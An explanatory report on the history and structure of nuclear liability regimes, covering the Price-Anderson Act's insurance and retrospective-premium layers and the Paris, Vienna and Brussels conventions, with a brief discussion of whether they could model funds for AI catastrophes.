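# Nuclear liability pools and conventions as models for AI catastrophe funds

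## Why nuclear power got its own accident law

Nuclear liability law determines who pays when a reactor accident injures people or damages property outside the plant. Most industries are covered by ordinary accident law, but nuclear power has had its own since 1957, when the United States passed the Price-Anderson Act. Similar international treaties followed in the 1960s. Under these laws, the company that runs a plant must carry insurance, and the rest of the industry, the state or both pay part of what the insurance does not cover. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now want a similar arrangement for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems.

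The American law grew out of a problem with private investment. Until 1954 the federal government held a monopoly on reactors and their fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build and own plants under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the field. Many companies showed interest but then hesitated, partly because profits looked distant and partly because one accident could cost more than a company owned. Green (1973), in *Nuclear Power*, explains that radioactive wastes called fission products build up in a reactor's fuel as it runs. They can cause a catastrophe only if they escape, and the damage then depends on the quantity released, the weather and how many people live downwind.

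In 1956, Willis Gale, chairman of the utility Commonwealth Edison, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that he saw no sound basis for risking the company's solvency, even if a catastrophe was unlikely. Charles Weaver of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, told the committee that he could not rule out an accident caused by "a great enough fool aided by a great enough conspiracy of circumstances". In 1957 General Electric, one of the two main suppliers of reactors, told the committee that it would leave the business unless Congress passed a law like Price-Anderson.

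The shortage of insurance was real, but these companies had something to gain and may have overstated their case. The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) reported that by mid-1957, before the Act passed, private organisations were already building or planning ten power reactors. Commonwealth Edison itself had begun full-scale construction near Joliet, Illinois, that spring, though it may have been counting on the law, which the committee had already approved once. Green, who helped to draft the 1954 Act as a Commission lawyer, recalls a tacit understanding to keep liability out of the 1954 debate, in case public alarm sank the bill. Industry executives met to discuss liability within weeks of the President signing it.

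### What an accident might cost

At first nobody wanted to name a figure. At the 1956 hearings Anderson mentioned an estimate of $5 billion, but it was a composite of a hundred guesses, and the organisation behind it did not want to sponsor it. The Atomic Energy Commission published official numbers in March 1957 in *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, a study by its Brookhaven National Laboratory usually known by its report number, WASH-740.

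The Brookhaven staff calculated the effects of the worst possible accidents at a typical power reactor with a heat output of 500 megawatts in a typical location. Their highest estimates were 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, the last largely because land would stay contaminated for a long time. Their lowest were no casualties and about $500,000 in damage. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, a 1959 account for actuaries, Butler points out that both ends of the range describe the complete meltdown of a large reactor. Some experts refused to estimate the chance of a serious loss at any one large reactor in a given year. Others shared their doubts but offered figures from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

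Green cautions that the top damage figures assume combinations of circumstances that experts regarded as incredible. But larger reactors increased the damage a worst-case accident could do. Brookhaven repeated the study in 1965, and as of 1973 the Commission had not released the results. Green presumes it wanted to avoid alarming the public. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the updated figures as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in property damage.

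### What insurers could offer

Insurance works by averaging. Suppose 10,000 households each face a one-in-1,000 chance this year of a fire that costs $200,000. An insurer can expect about ten fires and $2 million in claims, and it covers them by charging each household $200 plus expenses. In some years there will be fifteen fires, but a sound insurer can survive that.

Reactors fit this model badly. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists the obstacles: one loss can be catastrophic, nobody can predict it credibly, there are few plants to spread it over, and premium income is small. Multiplying the $7 billion of damage in WASH-740 by the experts' range of odds gives an average yearly loss per reactor of anywhere from $7 to $70,000. An insurer could not know which end of that range was nearer the truth, and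 whatever premium it charged, it would have to find the $7 billion if the accident came in the first year.

By Butler's account, a $5 million liability policy was still large shortly after the 1954 Act, and a customer could probably have assembled at most $20 million of cover in America and abroad. Reactor builders were asking for $50 million to $100 million, so in 1956 insurers formed pools, groups that jointly cover a risk too large for any one member. The organisers of the largest pool wrote to every shareholder-owned company listed in a trade directory as selling liability cover, and asked each one that joined to commit at least $25,000 per plant. By 1959 this pool had 141 members and could insure a single plant for $46.5 million. A second pool, of 105 mutual insurers (companies that belong to the policyholders they cover), added $13.5 million.

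Together that came to $60 million in coverage, four times the most any single American industrial plant had ever been able to buy, but less than one percent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Offering even this much was risky for the pools. The larger one expected premiums of between $500,000 and $1 million in 1959 from all the plants it covered, so one full loss would have used up between 47 and 93 years of premiums at that rate.

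About 30 percent of the capacity came from reinsurance, in which an insurer gives another insurer part of the premium in return for covering part of any loss. McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* gives the example of a contamination loss in Iowa for which an insurance company in Australia pays a small share. Because insurers had committed all they could to the pools, they also excluded nuclear damage from most other policies, including the standard homeowner's policy. A family living near a reactor could not simply insure its house against contamination, so it depended on whoever was liable for the accident being able to pay.

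### When the liable company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay for the harm it may cause. Its victims are not fully compensated, and it has too little reason to be careful. For example, a firm worth $100 million might run a plant with a one-in-100 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. A safety system that costs $5 million a year would remove the danger. The harm averages $10 million a year, so the system is worth buying for society as a whole. But the firm can lose at most $100 million, so its own losses average only $1 million a year, and it does better financially without the system.

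Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, records that Congress was concerned in 1957 that a very large accident would bankrupt the company and leave the injured with nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court majority that upheld the Act in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978) likewise thought a guaranteed fund was a fair exchange for a claim against a utility whose money might soon run out.

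Compulsory insurance provides money to pay claims against the firm and makes the firm pay for its risk in advance. It also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. A driver with full theft cover, for example, may stop locking the car. Insurers respond by making customers bear some of the loss and monitoring their behaviour. The pools did both in the policies that covered damage to the plants themselves. McClure describes compulsory deductibles and a clause that let the insurer suspend cover immediately if an inspector found a dangerous machine and the owner refused to take it out of service.

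### What Congress decided in 1957

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957), the Price-Anderson Act, states that its aims are "to protect the public and to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry". Congress wanted to make money available for victims and to stop the fear of ruinous claims from keeping investors away.

Sources disagree about whether the Act was meant mainly to protect the public or to clear the way for industry. Brown, writing for a group of energy contractors that the Act protects, calls protection of the public its principal purpose. Green thinks clearing the way for industry came first, and the hearings fit that view better. The Commission's original bill guaranteed no minimum sum for victims and withheld government money where the company had been grossly negligent. "We are trying to remove a roadblock", one of the Commission's officials testified. Committee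 members attacked the bill's weak protection for victims, and the final Act protected them much better. Democrats on the committee also wanted to get reactors built another way, by having the government build several itself. They could argue that if the public was to carry the risk, it should perhaps own the plants. Their bill passed the Senate in 1956 but failed in the House.

The Act required the owner of every large power reactor to carry as much private insurance as the market offered, which was $60 million. Above that, the government provided an indemnity, promising to reimburse liable parties for up to $500 million in total per accident. The Act capped all liability at $560 million, and if claims went higher, a court would divide the money among the victims. The cap was eight percent of the $7 billion estimate that Brookhaven had published six months earlier. The government charged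 commercial plants an annual indemnity fee of $30 per thousand kilowatts of heat output, or $15,000 for a reactor of the size in WASH-740.

Congress meant the indemnity to be temporary. It applied to plants licensed before August 1967, and the committee hoped that insurers would have enough experience by then to manage alone. They did not, and Congress has kept renewing the Act, most recently in 2024. After thirty years, the law-review critique *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry* already described it as a permanent feature of American policy.

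Under the original Act, money was also available only if somebody was legally liable, and Congress left that question to state law. Fault-based liability requires a victim to prove that someone was careless, while strict liability requires proof only of who caused the harm. Only a minority of American states had accepted strict liability, according to Green, and after a serious reactor accident much of the evidence of carelessness might be destroyed or out of reach for years. Congress fixed most of this problem in 1966 by requiring companies under the Act to give up certain defences after a major accident, so that a victim would have to show only that the accident caused the injury.

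A compensation scheme can be pre-funded, with cash or insurance in place before an accident, or it can collect the money afterwards. Ten farmers who fear barn fires can each pay $100 a year into a fund, or each can promise $1,000 to any of them whose barn burns down. The promise costs nothing in years without a fire. But if a drought has ruined three of the farmers by the time a barn burns, the promises yield at most $7,000 instead of $10,000. Price-Anderson began with a pre-funded layer of insurance and a government promise of more money above it. In 1975 Congress added a retrospective premium, which each reactor owner must pay only after an accident at any reactor has exhausted the insurance. These premiums now supply nearly all of the roughly $13 billion available per accident.

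### The common pattern

Nuclear liability regimes differ from country to country, but they share five elements:

- Liability is strict: the liable party pays whether or not anyone was at fault.
- One party, usually the plant's operator, carries all the liability or all of its cost. Lawyers call this channelling. The American version works through the cost, because the operator's insurance and the government's indemnity cover anyone who turns out to be liable, even an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into the reactor.
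- The operator must have insurance or some other financial security before it may run the plant.
- There is usually a liability cap, a legal maximum on what the operator, or the whole industry, must pay for one accident. Germany and Japan are among the countries without one.
- Public money stands above the private money. This government backstop may be a legal promise or only a general expectation that the state will step in.

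Writers on AI turned to this pattern because they expected the same difficulty. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of a major disaster in which such a model plays a central part, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by disabling a power grid. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the risks look as large and uncertain as those of nuclear power when it was new, and that developers are partly judgment-proof. Insurers have almost no record of such losses, and lawmakers want both protection and the technology. Trout considers the nuclear regime a success and expects insurers of AI developers to study the risks and monitor their customers much as nuclear insurers do, as a complement to regulation. The comparison is weakest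 for estimating damage in advance. For WASH-740, Brookhaven's staff could start from a known quantity of radioactive material, a map and the weather, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for an AI model.

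## How the Price-Anderson Act raises the money

In 1957 the federal government promised most of the money for claims from an American reactor accident, but today reactor owners promise most of it. After an accident, the damaged plant's insurance pays first, up to $500 million. If claims go higher, the owners of all large reactors in the country pay an equal amount per reactor, up to a limit. Congress decides who pays for claims above that limit.

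| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 large reactors | $158.0 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in all |
| Surcharge, if claims exceed both sums above | The same owners | $7.9 million per reactor, $0.75 billion in all |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |
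| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) give matching figures for 2025. The Commission, which licenses American reactors, adjusts the retrospective premiums for inflation at least once every five years and last did so in 2023. *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, by the insurance broker Rispoli (July 2026), describes the same two-tier structure. For this purpose, a large reactor is one that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, which includes every commercial reactor now running in the United States.

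### The insurance pool

Reactor owners buy the first layer from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the only pool that still writes nuclear liability insurance in the United States. ANI issues the policies, collects the premiums and handles the claims, but the money belongs to its member companies. Each member agrees in advance to pay a fixed share of any loss. If one member fails, the others do not have to cover its share.

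The ANI pool had 58 members in 1998 and 23 in 2019, according to a June 2021 draft of the Commission's report to Congress by Arceneaux and colleagues. The draft is attached to *Response Sheet* (Hanson, 2021), in which the Commission's chairman approved the report. Several companies left after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because ANI's policies cover terrorism, and one left after the Fukushima accident. The remaining members are mostly large insurers that keep more of the risk. Members kept 31 percent of the risk in 1998, passing the rest to reinsurers around the world, and 66 percent by 2019.

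In 2019 American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) passed 27 percent of the risk to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that belongs to the nuclear industry, and 7 percent to reinsurers abroad. The maximum policy was then $450 million, so the industry was insuring itself for about $122 million, and independent insurers covered the remaining $328 million or so.

After adjusting for inflation, insurers offered slightly less cover per plant in 2017 than in 1957. The maximum policy rose from $60 million to $450 million over that period, but $60 million in 1957 was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars. The later increase to $500 million did not keep up with inflation either.

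Premiums have grown relative to possible losses. According to the NRC, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor and about $1.5 million across all sites. Extra reactors at a site cost less to insure because they share the same $500 million in coverage. If there are still 56 sites, as there were in 2020, ANI collects about $84 million a year, and a full $500 million loss would use up six years of premiums. In 1959, the same calculation for the larger pool gave at least 47 years.

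Owners also get some of their premiums back. Under the industry credit rating plan, ANI puts a large part of each year's premium into a reserve for losses and refunds what is left after ten years. If claims across the industry stay low, owners end up paying well below the listed price.

The policy limit covers the whole life of the policy, so it does not reset each year. Claims and legal costs both reduce it. ANI has generally agreed to restore the full amount afterward, but it does not have to.

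### A $10 billion accident

Suppose an accident at one reactor does $10 billion of damage to the public. ANI pays the first $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors pay the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors owes $1 billion, whether or not the accident happened at one of them.

The owners do not have to pay all this at once. The Act limits each reactor's payment to $24.7 million a year, or about $2.3 billion for the whole industry. At that rate, $100 million per reactor would take four full yearly payments and another $1.2 million in the fifth year. Counting the insurance, victims could draw on about $2.8 billion after the first payment and $5.2 billion after the second. If the accident required the full $158 million per reactor, the owners would need almost six and a half years to pay it.

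Reactor owners would pay for the second tier of coverage only after an accident, so its value depends on whether they can pay then. The NRC's backgrounder describes this tier as funds that "contains about $15 billion", but the money has not been collected.

Congress set the yearly limit on premiums to protect the owners' finances, but the Congressional Research Service says it could also slow payments to the public. If the limit leaves a year's premiums short, the statute (OpenJurist, *42 U.S.C. § 2210*) requires the Commission to ask Congress for the difference or borrow it from the Treasury. Owners' later premiums then repay the advance with interest. Both options depend on a vote in Congress, because the Commission can borrow only as much as Congress has approved.

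In the example, the Treasury might have to advance up to about $7.2 billion in the first year. The real figure would probably be much lower because courts and insurers take years to settle claims after a large accident, though evacuated families would need money within days.

### What secures the owners' promise

The Act requires the Commission to ensure that owners can pay on time, and lets it guarantee their payments. In return, the Commission may take a lien on a company's plant and revenues, a legal claim it can enforce if the company does not repay. The company may also have to agree in advance to lose its licence automatically if it defaults. This threat works better on a company that can pay but would rather not than on one that has run out of money, because a plant earns nothing without a licence.

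The Act also limits each owner to its own share of the claims. If one company goes bankrupt, the Commission cannot bill the others for its unpaid share. The Commission would cover that share under a guarantee, so taxpayers would bear the loss until the Commission recovered the money from the company. An owner of several reactors can ask to pay less in a given year if the full payment would cause "undue financial hardship," but it must pay the difference later with interest.

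In 1976 Professor Melicher of the University of Colorado developed a way to test whether reactor owners could afford the premiums, by comparing possible premiums with the companies' earnings and cash flow. The Commission has repeated this analysis several times, most recently for the 2021 report. According to Hanson's draft, the companies studied could afford a yearly assessment of $20 million to $50 million. Above $50 million, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay.

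The yearly limit was $20.5 million at the time and is now $24.7 million, near the bottom of that range, so most owners could probably pay in an ordinary year. But the study used accounts from ordinary years, and a reactor disaster could leave owners with less money just as the bills arrived. Regulators might shut down other reactors of the same design for inspection, and lenders might charge nuclear companies more.

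Reactor closures weaken the second layer more gradually. The country had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020. When a plant closes for good, the Commission usually lets its owner reduce the insurance to $100 million and, once certain safety conditions are met, leave the retrospective premium plan. Each departure removes up to $165.9 million from the layer, including the surcharge. One closed reactor, San Onofre 1 in California, still takes part, so the plan has 95 members although only 94 reactors are running.

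Inflation adjustments have hidden this decline. In 1988 the two layers together could provide $7.34 billion, or $15.9 billion in 2019 dollars. By 2020 they could provide $13.4 billion, about 15 percent less in real terms. If 20 of the 95 reactors now in the plan left it, the total would fall from $16.3 billion to $12.9 billion. After a $10 billion accident, operators would then owe about $127 million for each remaining reactor, and collecting the money would take more than five years.

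### Above the cap

Once the owners have paid the premiums and surcharge, their liability ends. The Act commits Congress to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly, but it names no source of funds, and one Congress cannot force a later one to spend money. Congress could tax reactor owners, use general taxes, or decide that less is necessary than the victims think.

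If a federal court finds that claims may exceed the Act's cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, suggestions for raising the money and at least one compensation plan. The Senate then considers the plan under a fast-track procedure that limits debate to ten hours. In the meantime, payments to victims may not exceed 15 percent of the cap, about $2.4 billion, without the court's permission. The court must approve a plan for distributing the rest that reserves money for illnesses that may appear decades later.

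For the 2021 report, the Commission's staff gathered estimates that plant owners had made when applying to renew their licences. The estimated off-site cost of the most extreme accident modelled at each plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The two layers would more than cover the lowest estimate but only 29% of the highest, and payment of the rest would depend on Congress.

An accident that damages several reactors at once might raise the cap. Fukushima involved releases from three reactors. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar American accident would have a cap of $47.8 billion, counting each release as a separate incident with its own round of retrospective premiums. Every reactor in the country would owe up to $498 million. The Commission may reduce the yearly payments when more than one incident occurs in a year, so collecting the money could take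 far longer than in the $10 billion example.

### How the government withdrew

In 1965 Congress decided that the $500 million federal indemnity would shrink by whatever amount insurers offered above the original $60 million. The insurance grew slowly, to $160 million by 1979.

In 1975 Congress created the retrospective premium and set it at $5 million per reactor. Each new reactor then reduced the government's indemnity by $5 million. In November 1982 the Commission licensed the eightieth large reactor. Eighty premiums of $5 million made $400 million, and with $160 million of insurance the total reached the $560 million cap, so the government's indemnity for large reactors fell to zero.

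Inflation was much of the reason the government could stop sharing the risk by 1982. The cap had stayed at $560 million for twenty-five years, while its value in 2019 dollars fell from $5 billion to $1.5 billion, so victims had lost most of their original protection. To keep its original value, the cap would have had to rise to about $1.9 billion by 1982, and the private layers would have covered less than a third of that.

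In 1988, nine years after the accident at Three Mile Island, Congress raised the retrospective premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, which increased the money available from about $700 million to $7.34 billion. The increase was a compromise between what victims might need and what owners could afford. Congress raised the premium again in 2005, to $95.8 million, and inflation adjustments have since brought it to $158 million.

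The government's annual fee for a reactor of the size in the Brookhaven study was $15,000 while the indemnity lasted. That was enough to cover, on average, one total loss of $500 million every 33,000 years of operation. Experts' most pessimistic odds at the time were one in 100,000, so by their figures the government was charging enough. But those figures were guesses, and the Act set the same rate for every commercial plant, regardless of location. The Act let the Commission reduce the fee as private cover grew, to a minimum of $100 a year.

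Some federal indemnity remains. The Department of Energy still indemnifies the companies that run its nuclear sites, for up to $16.6 billion per accident. Universities with research reactors get up to $500 million in federal cover above the first $250,000. The original cap of $560 million still applies to reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts.

The Act's treatment of small reactors may become important if companies build many of them. The American company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Under the rules the Congressional Research Service described in 2025, the whole plant would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would cover further claims up to $560 million. Its owner would pay no retrospective premiums after an accident elsewhere. If each of the six reactors produced 120 megawatts, the plant would join the retrospective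 premium plan but count as a single reactor. Its owner would then owe up to $165.9 million, rather than the $995.6 million due if the six reactors were counted separately.

If small reactors replaced a country's large ones, the second layer could therefore hold less money and federal indemnity could grow, without a vote on either change. Rispoli notes that the existing requirements were written for large water-cooled reactors, and expects regulators and insurers to look more closely at the risk of each new design. The Commission has been studying higher cover for the smallest reactors.

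The draft of the 2021 report recommended renewing the Act for ten years, so that Congress could review it once the effects of closures and new designs were clearer. Hanson (2021) described the recommended changes as modest in the letter sending the final version to Congress that December. Congress renewed the Act for forty years rather than ten, to the end of 2065. The extension was part of the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024, though some accounts credit it to the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear licensing law from the same year. Reactors covered before the deadline stay covered for as long as they operate.

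### Who has cover, and what victims must prove

Under ordinary accident law, a family harmed by a reactor might have to sue the owner, the designer, the maker of a faulty valve and the firm that maintained it. Each would blame the others, and each would need its own insurance. The American form of channelling avoids this by having the plant's policy cover everyone who may be liable except the federal government. The family can bring its claim to the owner even if the valve maker was at fault.

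This arrangement also makes better use of insurers' capacity. If the owner and four suppliers each bought a separate $100 million policy, insurers would have to commit $500 million, but a family whose claim succeeded only against one supplier could collect at most $100 million. A single shared policy makes the whole $500 million available whoever is at fault. The drawback is that suppliers have little to lose from damage outside the plant, even when their own mistake caused it.

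Victims do not always benefit from strict liability, because the waiver of defences that Congress added in 1966 applies only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". An accident qualifies if the Commission decides that the release of radioactive material beyond the site was substantial and has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage there. Owners and insurers then cannot argue that nobody was careless or that the victim was partly to blame. They also cannot argue that the claim is too old if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. In 1966 Congress also set a limit of ten years from the accident, which it extended to twenty in 1975 and removed in 1988.

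In a smaller accident, victims may still have to show that the owner did something wrong. Following a 1995 appeals court decision in the Three Mile Island lawsuits, most federal courts ask whether the owner exceeded federal radiation limits. This gives owners a clear standard, but a person who falls ill after a dose within the limits will usually lose.

Even with the full waiver, victims must prove that the accident caused their injury, which can be impossible for cancer. Suppose that 100 people in a town would have developed a certain cancer anyway, and radiation from an accident raises the number to 130. For each patient, the chance that the accident was responsible is 30 in 130, or 23 percent. Most states require a victim to show that the accident was more likely than not the cause. None of the 130 can show this, so the owner pays nothing for the 30 extra cancers.

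A presidential commission that Congress ordered in 1988 proposed paying people in proportion to the probability that the accident caused their cancer. Each patient in the example would receive 23 percent of full compensation, as long as that was above whatever minimum Congress set. The commission rejected the simpler idea of paying everyone who had been exposed and later developed cancer, because owners would then pay for many illnesses they had not caused. Congress held hearings on the commission's 1990 proposals but did not adopt them.

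The law on punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer beyond the cost of the harm, is also unsettled. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, a 1984 case about the release of nuclear material, the Supreme Court allowed them. In 1988 Congress barred courts from awarding them against anyone for whom the United States is "obligated to make payments" under an indemnity agreement. The 1995 appeal court decided that this ban protects only federal money. On that reading, victims can seek punitive damages from the owner of a large reactor, but the awards come out of the same limited layers that compensate everyone else. The court suggested paying for injuries first. At least one lower court has read the ban more broadly, and the draft of the 2021 report recommended that Congress clarify it.

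### The claims record

From 1957 to the end of 2018, people filed claims with ANI over 243 alleged incidents. ANI paid about $522 million in losses and expenses, an average of just over $2 million per incident. Some of these claims came under policies that the Act does not require, so the total slightly overstates what Price-Anderson insurance has paid. No accident has exceeded the first layer, so no owner has had to pay a retrospective premium.

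The largest payments followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Insurers were providing $140 million of coverage at the time. Money was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Insurance adjusters advanced families cash for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they did not spend. Families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families.

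The lawsuits took much longer, and the last ended in 2003. People filed more than 150 cases in various courts, which led Congress in 1988 to let defendants move all such cases to federal court. The insurers settled a class action over economic losses. Altogether, the insurers paid about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses.

The first layer has worked well in its one large test, the Three Mile Island accident. The insurers paid quickly because the cover and the adjusters were already in place, but the accident was also easy for liability insurance to handle. The draft of the 2021 report found no detectable health effects among workers or the public, and most of the damage was inside the owner's own plant, which liability insurance does not cover. The cleanup there took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers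 paid out in liability claims and expenses. The Commission now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance at each site to stabilise and decontaminate a damaged reactor. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is the only company that sells it.

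## How the Paris and Vienna conventions assign liability and share the cost

Congress wrote the Price-Anderson Act for one large country that mostly built its own reactors. Western European countries were smaller and closer together, so fallout from one plant could harm people under several legal systems, and they wanted to import fuel and equipment. They agreed on common liability rules in 1960. Three years later, governments adopted similar rules for the rest of the world. The system now has four main treaties:

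- The Paris Convention (1960) sets liability rules for 16 countries, most of them in western Europe. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) looks after it.
- The Brussels Supplementary Convention (1963) adds public money in 13 of those countries.
- The Vienna Convention (1963) sets similar rules for countries anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks after it. A protocol of 1997 strengthened it, but only for countries that have ratified the protocol.
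- The Convention on Supplementary Compensation (1997) adds public money from an international fund. Members of the Paris or Vienna convention can join, and so can other countries with compatible laws, such as the United States.

Foreign suppliers had pressed for a treaty. They hesitated to sell fuel and equipment to Europe because an accident might expose them to unlimited claims, according to the IAEA's *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a commentary by the agency's liability experts. The governments of exporting countries shared this worry. The preamble to the treaty's current text, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), gives the same two aims as Price-Anderson: adequate compensation for victims and no obstacle to the growth of nuclear power.

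### What a victim can claim, and where

Suppose a reactor in France releases radioactive material, and a Swiss dairy farmer has to destroy contaminated milk. Both countries belong to the Paris and Brussels conventions.

A claimant must prove that a nuclear accident caused the loss, but not that anyone was careless. The Vienna Convention calls this liability "absolute". The operator must pay even if a saboteur caused the accident and nobody could have stopped it.

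Operators are not liable under the conventions if the accident was directly due to armed conflict, civil war or insurrection. Ukraine belongs to the Vienna Convention, so people harmed by a military strike on one of its reactors might have no claim against the operator. The 1963 Vienna text also exempts operators from liability for accidents caused by "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", unless national law provides otherwise. The 1997 Protocol and the revised Paris Convention dropped that exemption. A court may also reduce or refuse compensation to a victim whose own gross negligence contributed to the damage.

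Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, victims of a nuclear accident can claim only from the plant's operator or, where national law allows, directly from its insurer. This rule, called legal channelling, differs from the American version in freeing suppliers from all liability to victims. It also covers transport, so an operator that sends spent fuel by train is usually liable for leaks until another operator takes responsibility for the fuel.

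Operators must carry insurance or other financial security, and the state must pay if that security fails. If an insurer goes bankrupt after the French accident, for example, France must cover the shortfall, up to the limit of the operator's liability. This is a firmer commitment than Price-Anderson's, under which help for a bankrupt reactor owner may depend on a guarantee from the Commission or a vote in Congress.

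The original treaties covered death, injury and property damage, and largely left other losses to national law. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, governments extended coverage to the costs of preventing further damage and restoring the environment, and to some purely economic losses. A fishing company might now claim for income lost because a lake was contaminated, even though it does not own the lake or the fish. National law still determines the extent to which these additional losses are covered.

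Under the revised Paris Convention, a farmer whose milk is contaminated has ten years from the accident to claim, while someone who develops cancer has thirty. A country may also require victims to claim within three years of learning about the damage and who is liable for it. The 1963 Vienna Convention normally allows only ten years, even for injuries, partly so that operators and insurers don't have to keep money in reserve for decades. Some cancers may take longer than ten years to appear.

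French courts would hear the farmer's claim, because the accident happened in France. Having one country's courts hear all the claims prevents courts in several countries from each awarding money from the same limited fund, which might leave nothing for later claimants. But it also means the farmer must sue abroad, under foreign law. In the 1990s Austria, Egypt, Israel, the Netherlands and Turkey proposed an international tribunal or claims commission, but governments could not agree on one. Courts in the other Paris countries must enforce the French judgment without reopening the case. The Vienna Convention has a similar rule, with exceptions for fraud, an unfair hearing or a conflict with basic public policy.

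French courts must treat the farmer like a French claimant. If claims come to €3 billion and only €1.5 billion is available, France may decide how to divide the money, for instance by paying everyone half of their claim or paying injury claims first, but it may not favour its own citizens.

Equal treatment applies only to damage in places that the treaty covers. The original Paris Convention excluded damage in non-member countries unless national law extended the cover. The revised version includes non-members that have no nuclear installations, offer equivalent benefits in return, or are linked to it through the Vienna Convention and the 1988 joint protocol. For example, Irish victims of a British accident could share in the first €700 million although Ireland has not joined the Paris Convention. They would have no right to the Brussels Convention money above that amount, because Ireland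 has not joined that convention either.

### Three layers of European money

The revised Paris and Brussels conventions took effect on January 1, 2022. They provide at least €1.5 billion for an accident at an ordinary nuclear power plant:

- The operator provides at least €700 million through insurance or other security.
- The country where the plant stands provides public money from there up to €1.2 billion.
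- All the Brussels members together provide the last €300 million.

If the French accident did €1.4 billion of damage, the operator would owe €700 million, France would owe €500 million, and the Brussels members, including France, would jointly owe €200 million. Only the operator's layer is funded in advance. Governments have to raise the rest after the accident, as American reactor owners do with their retrospective premiums.

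The *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention* (2004) divides the last layer among the member countries, 35 percent by national income and 65 percent by the heat output of their reactors. A country with a fifth of the members' income and half of their reactor output would pay 7 percent of the total for its income and 32.5 percent for its reactors, or €118.5 million if the full €300 million were called. Countries without reactors pay only the income-based part.

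The new amounts were a large increase. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021), operators previously had to provide at least 5 million special drawing rights (SDRs). SDRs are an accounting unit of the International Monetary Fund, and 5 million were worth about €6 million. Many countries had already set higher amounts in their own laws, so actual cover rose by less than the treaty minimum did.

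Governments agreed on the increase in 2004 but took almost eighteen years to bring it into force. European Union members had to ratify together, and insurers were reluctant to cover environmental damage, or injury claims made more than ten years after an accident. Insurers eventually agreed to cover environmental damage, but in most member countries they still do not cover the later injury claims, so operators need another form of security for those.

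Britain's nuclear insurance pool raised its capacity from about €200 million in 2004 to €1.2 billion by 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* (2021). A British ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2021), announced that operators' liability would rise from €140 million to as much as €1.2 billion over five years. At €1.2 billion, the operator's layer of cover replaces the British government's. The American pool's limit, by contrast, was slightly lower in real terms in 2017 than in 1957. The difference suggests that insurers may offer more when a government sets a higher requirement and gives them years to prepare, though one country's experience is not enough to tell how large that effect is.

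Even so, the European total is only about a tenth of the American one. The Paris countries had 105 operating reactors in 2021, slightly more than the 95 in the American premium plan. If their owners each promised $158 million per reactor, as American owners do, they would raise about $16.6 billion. Under the treaties, taxpayers fund the upper layers instead, and operators don't have to pay for one another's accidents.

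### How the other treaties compare

| Treaties | Basic amount | Additional public money | Usual time limit for injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Brussels, before 2022 | 5 million SDRs (about €6 million) from the operator | Enough to reach 300 million SDRs (about €372 million) | 10 years |
| Paris and Brussels, since 2022 | €700 million from the operator | Enough to reach €1.5 billion | 30 years |
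| Vienna, 1963 | $5 million at the 1963 gold price from the operator | None | 10 years |
| Vienna with the 1997 Protocol | 300 million SDRs (about €370 million), normally at least half from the operator | None | 30 years |
| Supplementary Compensation | At least 300 million SDRs from the operator, the state or both | A shared fund of perhaps 300 million SDRs | Depends on the member's other treaties and laws |

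The euro values for the 1997 treaties use the exchange rate from May 2020, when 300 million SDRs were worth $411 million. All the basic amounts are minimums. The revised Paris Convention and the 1997 treaties let countries set lower liability for operators of less dangerous installations.

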